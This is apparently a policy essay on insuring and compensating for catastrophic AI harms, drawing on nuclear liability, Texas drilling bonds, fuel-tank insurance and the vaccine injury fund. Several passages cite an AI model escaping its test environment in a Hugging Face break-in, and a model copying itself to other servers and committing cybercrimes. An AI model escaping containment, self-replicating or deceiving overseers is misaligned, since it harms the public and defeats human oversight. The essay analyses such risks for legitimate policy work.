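Suppose an insurer covers a million drivers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10,000 loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and the actual total will rarely differ from that by more than a few million. Now suppose it instead covers 1,000 businesses that all rely on the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw costing every one of them $10 million at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, so it has to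 keep $10 billion available. If investors want a return 5 percentage points above the safe rate for putting that money at risk, annual premiums have to rise by $500 million, to six times the expected loss.

A lack of precedent makes pricing harder still. Ten years without a catastrophe are 99% likely if the annual chance of one is 1 in 1,000, and almost certain if it is 1 in 100,000. Ten years of claims records would therefore hardly help an insurer choose between the two figures, although the first justifies a premium 100 times larger than the second.

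Insurers can instead study how an accident would happen and estimate the probability of each step. Nuclear insurers do this with specialist engineers who inspect the plants (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). For an AI escape, insurers might estimate how often a model tries to leave its test environment, how often the containment fails and how often staff notice in time. The Hugging Face break-in provides some evidence on all three rates, but they could be different for the next model.

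*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses the classic tests of insurability into six, including whether losses happen by chance, whether the largest possible loss has a limit, and whether customer and insurer can agree on a premium. An accidental AI catastrophe probably passes the first of these tests. It fails the second unless a law sets a limit, and without one the premium is likely to be unaffordable.

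### What insurers cover in 2026

The insurance that developers can buy is small compared with the harms at issue. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage in state laws. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover for such liabilities, but nobody sells it.

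Insurers are also excluding AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published a form that excludes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI (National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to policies covering directors and professional errors.

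The insurer Berkley has gone furthest, with an exclusion for any claim attributable to the use or development of AI "by any person or entity". Under that wording, a company might have no cover if a customer sued it because a criminal's AI-built worm had spread through the company's network, even if the company had never used AI.

Specialised AI insurance policies fill some of these gaps, but Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer cannot explain. Read strictly, that exclusion could apply to every frontier model.

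In its filing to go public in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had not even fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A law that required $200 billion of insurance now would in effect ban frontier AI, because the market cannot supply that much cover. Some legislators might want a ban, but they should say so openly. A more practical law would require as much cover as the market can supply and raise the amount as the market grows. It would also have to forbid policies from excluding catastrophic losses, since a developer could otherwise comply by buying a policy that does not cover them.

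### Three layers for a nuclear accident

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when utilities wanted to build nuclear reactors that could do more damage than any of them could pay for. It passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what reactor owners owe and ensures that money is available up to that limit. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

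| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own insurance | Private insurers, for a premium the owner pays in advance | $500 million |
| Shared industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

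The average site with one reactor paid only about $1.1 million in 2025 for the first layer, which provides $500 million of cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay nothing for the second layer until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. Collecting the full pool would therefore take more than six years, and some victims might wait that long for compensation.

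The Act makes reactor owners liable for all damage to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims know whom to sue, and after a severe release the owner has to give up most of its legal defences. Channelling also makes the risk easier to insure. If the valve maker, the builder and the owner each needed cover for the same accident, insurers would have to reserve money for it three times. But a careless supplier pays no damages, so the owner has to police its suppliers.

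The system worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, some of whom later returned the unspent money. They also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. Insurers paid about $71 million in all, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

No American accident has exhausted the first layer, so nobody knows how well the shared pool would work. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, where damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, suggests that the pool could be too small. Liability for a similar accident at three reactors on one American site would be capped at $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy for nuclear power. Supporters answer that victims get an assured payment, probably sooner than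 through ordinary lawsuits.

A shared pool would be useful for frontier AI. Suppose five developers each promised to contribute $20 billion after any member's accident. If the developer responsible had $50 billion of its own, victims could collect up to $130 billion, including $80 billion from the other four members. Each member would also have a strong reason to monitor the others. But an AI catastrophe could frighten customers and investors away from all five companies just when the pool had to collect from them.

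### Trout's cap and Weil's objection

Trout would adapt this system to AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might refer to the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of weapon, or harm to critical infrastructure. Because it includes near misses, it might cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

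Exclusive developer liability makes sense if an agent escapes from its developer's test, because the developer had the best chance of preventing the accident. It is harder to defend when a hobbyist removes the safeguards from a published model. The hobbyist would owe the victims nothing, although the law could let the developer recover some of the money from the hobbyist.

Weil objects that a cap shifts the largest risks to the public. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a cap well above the developer's assets, combined with insurance, is an improvement. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $1 trillion in harm. Without a cap or insurance, the developer pays 5% of the harm. With a $200 billion cap and enough insurance to reach it, the developer and its insurers pay 20%, and the public bears $800 billion instead of $950 billion.

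The reply is sound on those terms, but it depends on where Congress sets the cap. The nuclear law sets it at the most insurance the industry can get. If Congress copied that rule for AI and insurers offered only $10 billion, the developer would owe at most $10 billion instead of up to $50 billion, and it would have less reason to be careful. The cap should therefore always exceed the developer's own assets and rise as the developer grows.

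Trout also argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably produce little extra care and would mainly discourage developers from training models. In the earlier two-firm illustration, however, the riskier firm would spend about $62 million on care if it had to count all harm up to $200 billion, and about $140 million if it had to count harm up to $1 trillion. Those figures are invented, but nobody has measured the real relationship between liability and care either. If a model could plausibly do $1 trillion of harm, discouraging a company from training it might be liability's most valuable effect.

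### The state as last insurer

Victims are not compensated for losses above the cap unless someone else pays. Some people in the industry have asked the US government to do so, Hindustan Times reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favours a public backstop above the private layers, partly because insurers might otherwise withdraw suddenly after a large loss. In return for promising to pay, the government could demand better security, more disclosure or a contribution to the cost. The paper also notes that the nuclear scheme has so far made a modest profit for the government, helped by the absence of any accident large enough to reach the public layer.

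Giving AI developers a free government backstop would be a mistake. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state support can let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses, and might lead countries to compete by weakening their AI rules. Because the government could hardly refuse to help victims after a disaster, it bears the risk anyway and might as well charge developers for it beforehand.

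*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run of a model above a certain level of computing power. If a run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be about $100 million. This resembles the tax on risk in Shavell's pollution example. Neither a company nor the government could pay for human extinction, but a fee collected in advance still gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk.

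A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. To estimate how likely each one is, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose the survey asks whether a training run has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and also asks each expert to predict the others' answers. If 40% answer yes when the experts had predicted only 20%, those who said yes earn more because their answer was more common than predicted. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more widespread than other people do, so honesty is each expert's best strategy as long as most of the others are honest.

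Developers would be tempted to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and punishing collusion. The method still rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if nobody understands a new model, the experts can all answer sincerely and be wrong. But even a rough fee is better than none, because charging nothing implies that the risk is zero.

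The fees could pay for safety research, which Weil concedes liability rewards too little. Under Trout's matching formula, a project gets more public money when more developers contribute to it. Four developers that each gave $1 million would bring a project's total funding to $16 million, while one developer that gave $4 million would attract no public money. The formula favours work that several companies find useful, such as a better test for deception.

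### When insurers make companies safer

In a 2025 article, Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard, but only where companies already take too little care and insurers can observe and influence what they do. Insurers can do little about small accidents that harm customers, because unsafe products already lose sales, but they can do much more about large accidents that harm third parties. His example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

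Insurance could also restrain the most optimistic developer. In the earlier example of five developers, only the one that most underestimated the risk went ahead, expecting to earn $150 million. An insurer that knew the true risk would charge at least $200 million, so that developer would hold back too. But if several insurers competed for its business, it would buy from whichever most underestimated the risk, and the problem would return.

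This is one reason to favour Trout's conclusion that a single specialised insurer should cover catastrophic risks for the few leading developers. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would forbid a developer to rely on an insurer that it owns alone. A single insurer could also pay for safety research without the risk that a competitor would copy the results. He doubts that such an insurer would appear without a law requiring it. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, though his proposal would not obviously favour his employer.

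The nuclear industry offers some support. The mutual that insures reactor owners' property requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute reported its concerns to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. But those owners were also subject to a strict federal regulator, so insurance alone cannot explain their safety record. Trout himself does not expect insurance to replace regulation.

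### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

Texas provides the best test of whether compulsory cover works on companies that cannot pay for the damage they cause. Oil and gas drillers there could go bankrupt and leave wells unplugged, which can pollute groundwater. A 2001 law made every driller post a bond. Most small firms bought the bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the firm went out of business and left damage behind. Insurers charged more to drillers with weak finances or poor safety records.

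Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could measure the effect well because each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied, often many years before, so it was close to random. Detailed results are in the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

- The share of firms that left the industry rose by about 5 percentage points, to 16% in the year the rule took effect. It reached 28% among the smallest fifth of firms and barely changed among the largest.
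- The smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5%.
- Departing firms had abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule, and abandoned about three a month afterwards.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and well blowouts by 69%.

Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change, to account for any industry-wide improvement. By this comparison, blowouts fell by 51%, a smaller but still large drop. He could not match blowouts to particular firms, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from small firms. The evidence on water violations is clearer. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that small drillers' violations fell noticeably while large drillers' did not. Much of the improvement came about because the drillers with the worst records left and larger firms with better records took over most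 of their production.

A study of underground fuel tanks shows the effect of pricing. From the late 1980s, federal rules required petrol stations to prove they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana helped by creating public funds, which typically charged about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty it was. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its station owners had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

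Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's premiums ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy but saved over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. One of three insurers refused to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975.

In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years. After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to the other two states. That prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Only one state changed its system, so something else specific to Michigan could explain part of the fall. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep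 their premiums down, but hiding one risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank.

Both studies concern familiar accidents. American fuel tanks develop thousands of new leaks a year, and engineers understand why a double wall helps. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes and cannot be nearly as sure which precautions justify a discount. The tank study is therefore weak evidence that insurers could price catastrophic AI risk well. It is better evidence about public schemes, because it shows what happens when a fund charges careful and careless customers the same. Nuclear plants' old indemnity fees had a similar fault, since they depended only on power output.

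The Texas drilling result applies to AI somewhat better, because an insurer can see, without any record of past catastrophes, that a start-up with $1 billion could not pay for one. Even an insurer that could not observe a company's safety work would make the dangerous activity more expensive for the firms least able to pay for the harm. But the large Texas drillers had better environmental records than the small ones, and nobody has shown that richer AI developers are safer.

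Companies may also move the risk to other firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells with low revenue are especially likely to pass to firms with low revenue, and that owners are less likely to plug a well after a transfer. A frontier developer could put a risky training run into a subsidiary with few assets. An insurance law should therefore make the parent company responsible, and keep it responsible if it transfers the model.

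### Paying victims without a lawsuit

Even a well-insured developer pays only if victims win their suits, and the worm's victims might never learn which model helped build it. A no-fault fund avoids this problem by paying people who suffered a certain kind of injury, whoever was to blame. Workers' compensation is one example, but the US programme for vaccine injuries is closer to what might be needed for AI because it spreads the cost across an industry.

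Congress created that programme in 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market. People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A table lists certain injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If a case matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused the injury. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion and replaced most suits against manufacturers, but it limits compensation to $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering.

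A similar fund could pay the families of the 200 people the worm killed, even before anyone had traced it. The fund would have to decide what counts as an AI injury, which is harder than deciding what counts as a vaccine injury because AI has no equivalent of the medical record showing who received a dose. For a worm, it could rely on investigators' finding that an AI model had written the code. If a chatbot may have encouraged someone's delusions, no table of injuries could establish the cause, and a court would probably do better.

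The fund would also weaken deterrence if it replaced lawsuits. A flat tax on AI companies would repeat the mistake of the fuel-tank funds by charging careful and careless developers the same amount. The public does not depend on lawsuits to keep vaccines safe, because a federal agency must approve each vaccine before it can be sold, but frontier developers need no such approval. Congress could restore some of the lost deterrence by basing each developer's contribution on its risk and by letting the fund sue a careless developer to recover what it had paid.

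The case for the fund would be much weaker if taxpayers rather than developers financed it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* finds that few scholars support fully state-funded compensation schemes unless the government takes part in the risky activity or directly benefits from it. An accident with a model the government had helped develop might fall under this exception.

A fund can also compensate more deaths than the courts would with the same money. At the vaccine programme's $250,000 per death, $10 billion would cover 40,000 deaths, compared with 1,000 at the value federal agencies place on a life. Each family would receive far less than a court might award, but if the catastrophe had bankrupted the developer, a smaller payment within months could be worth more than a large judgment they could not collect.
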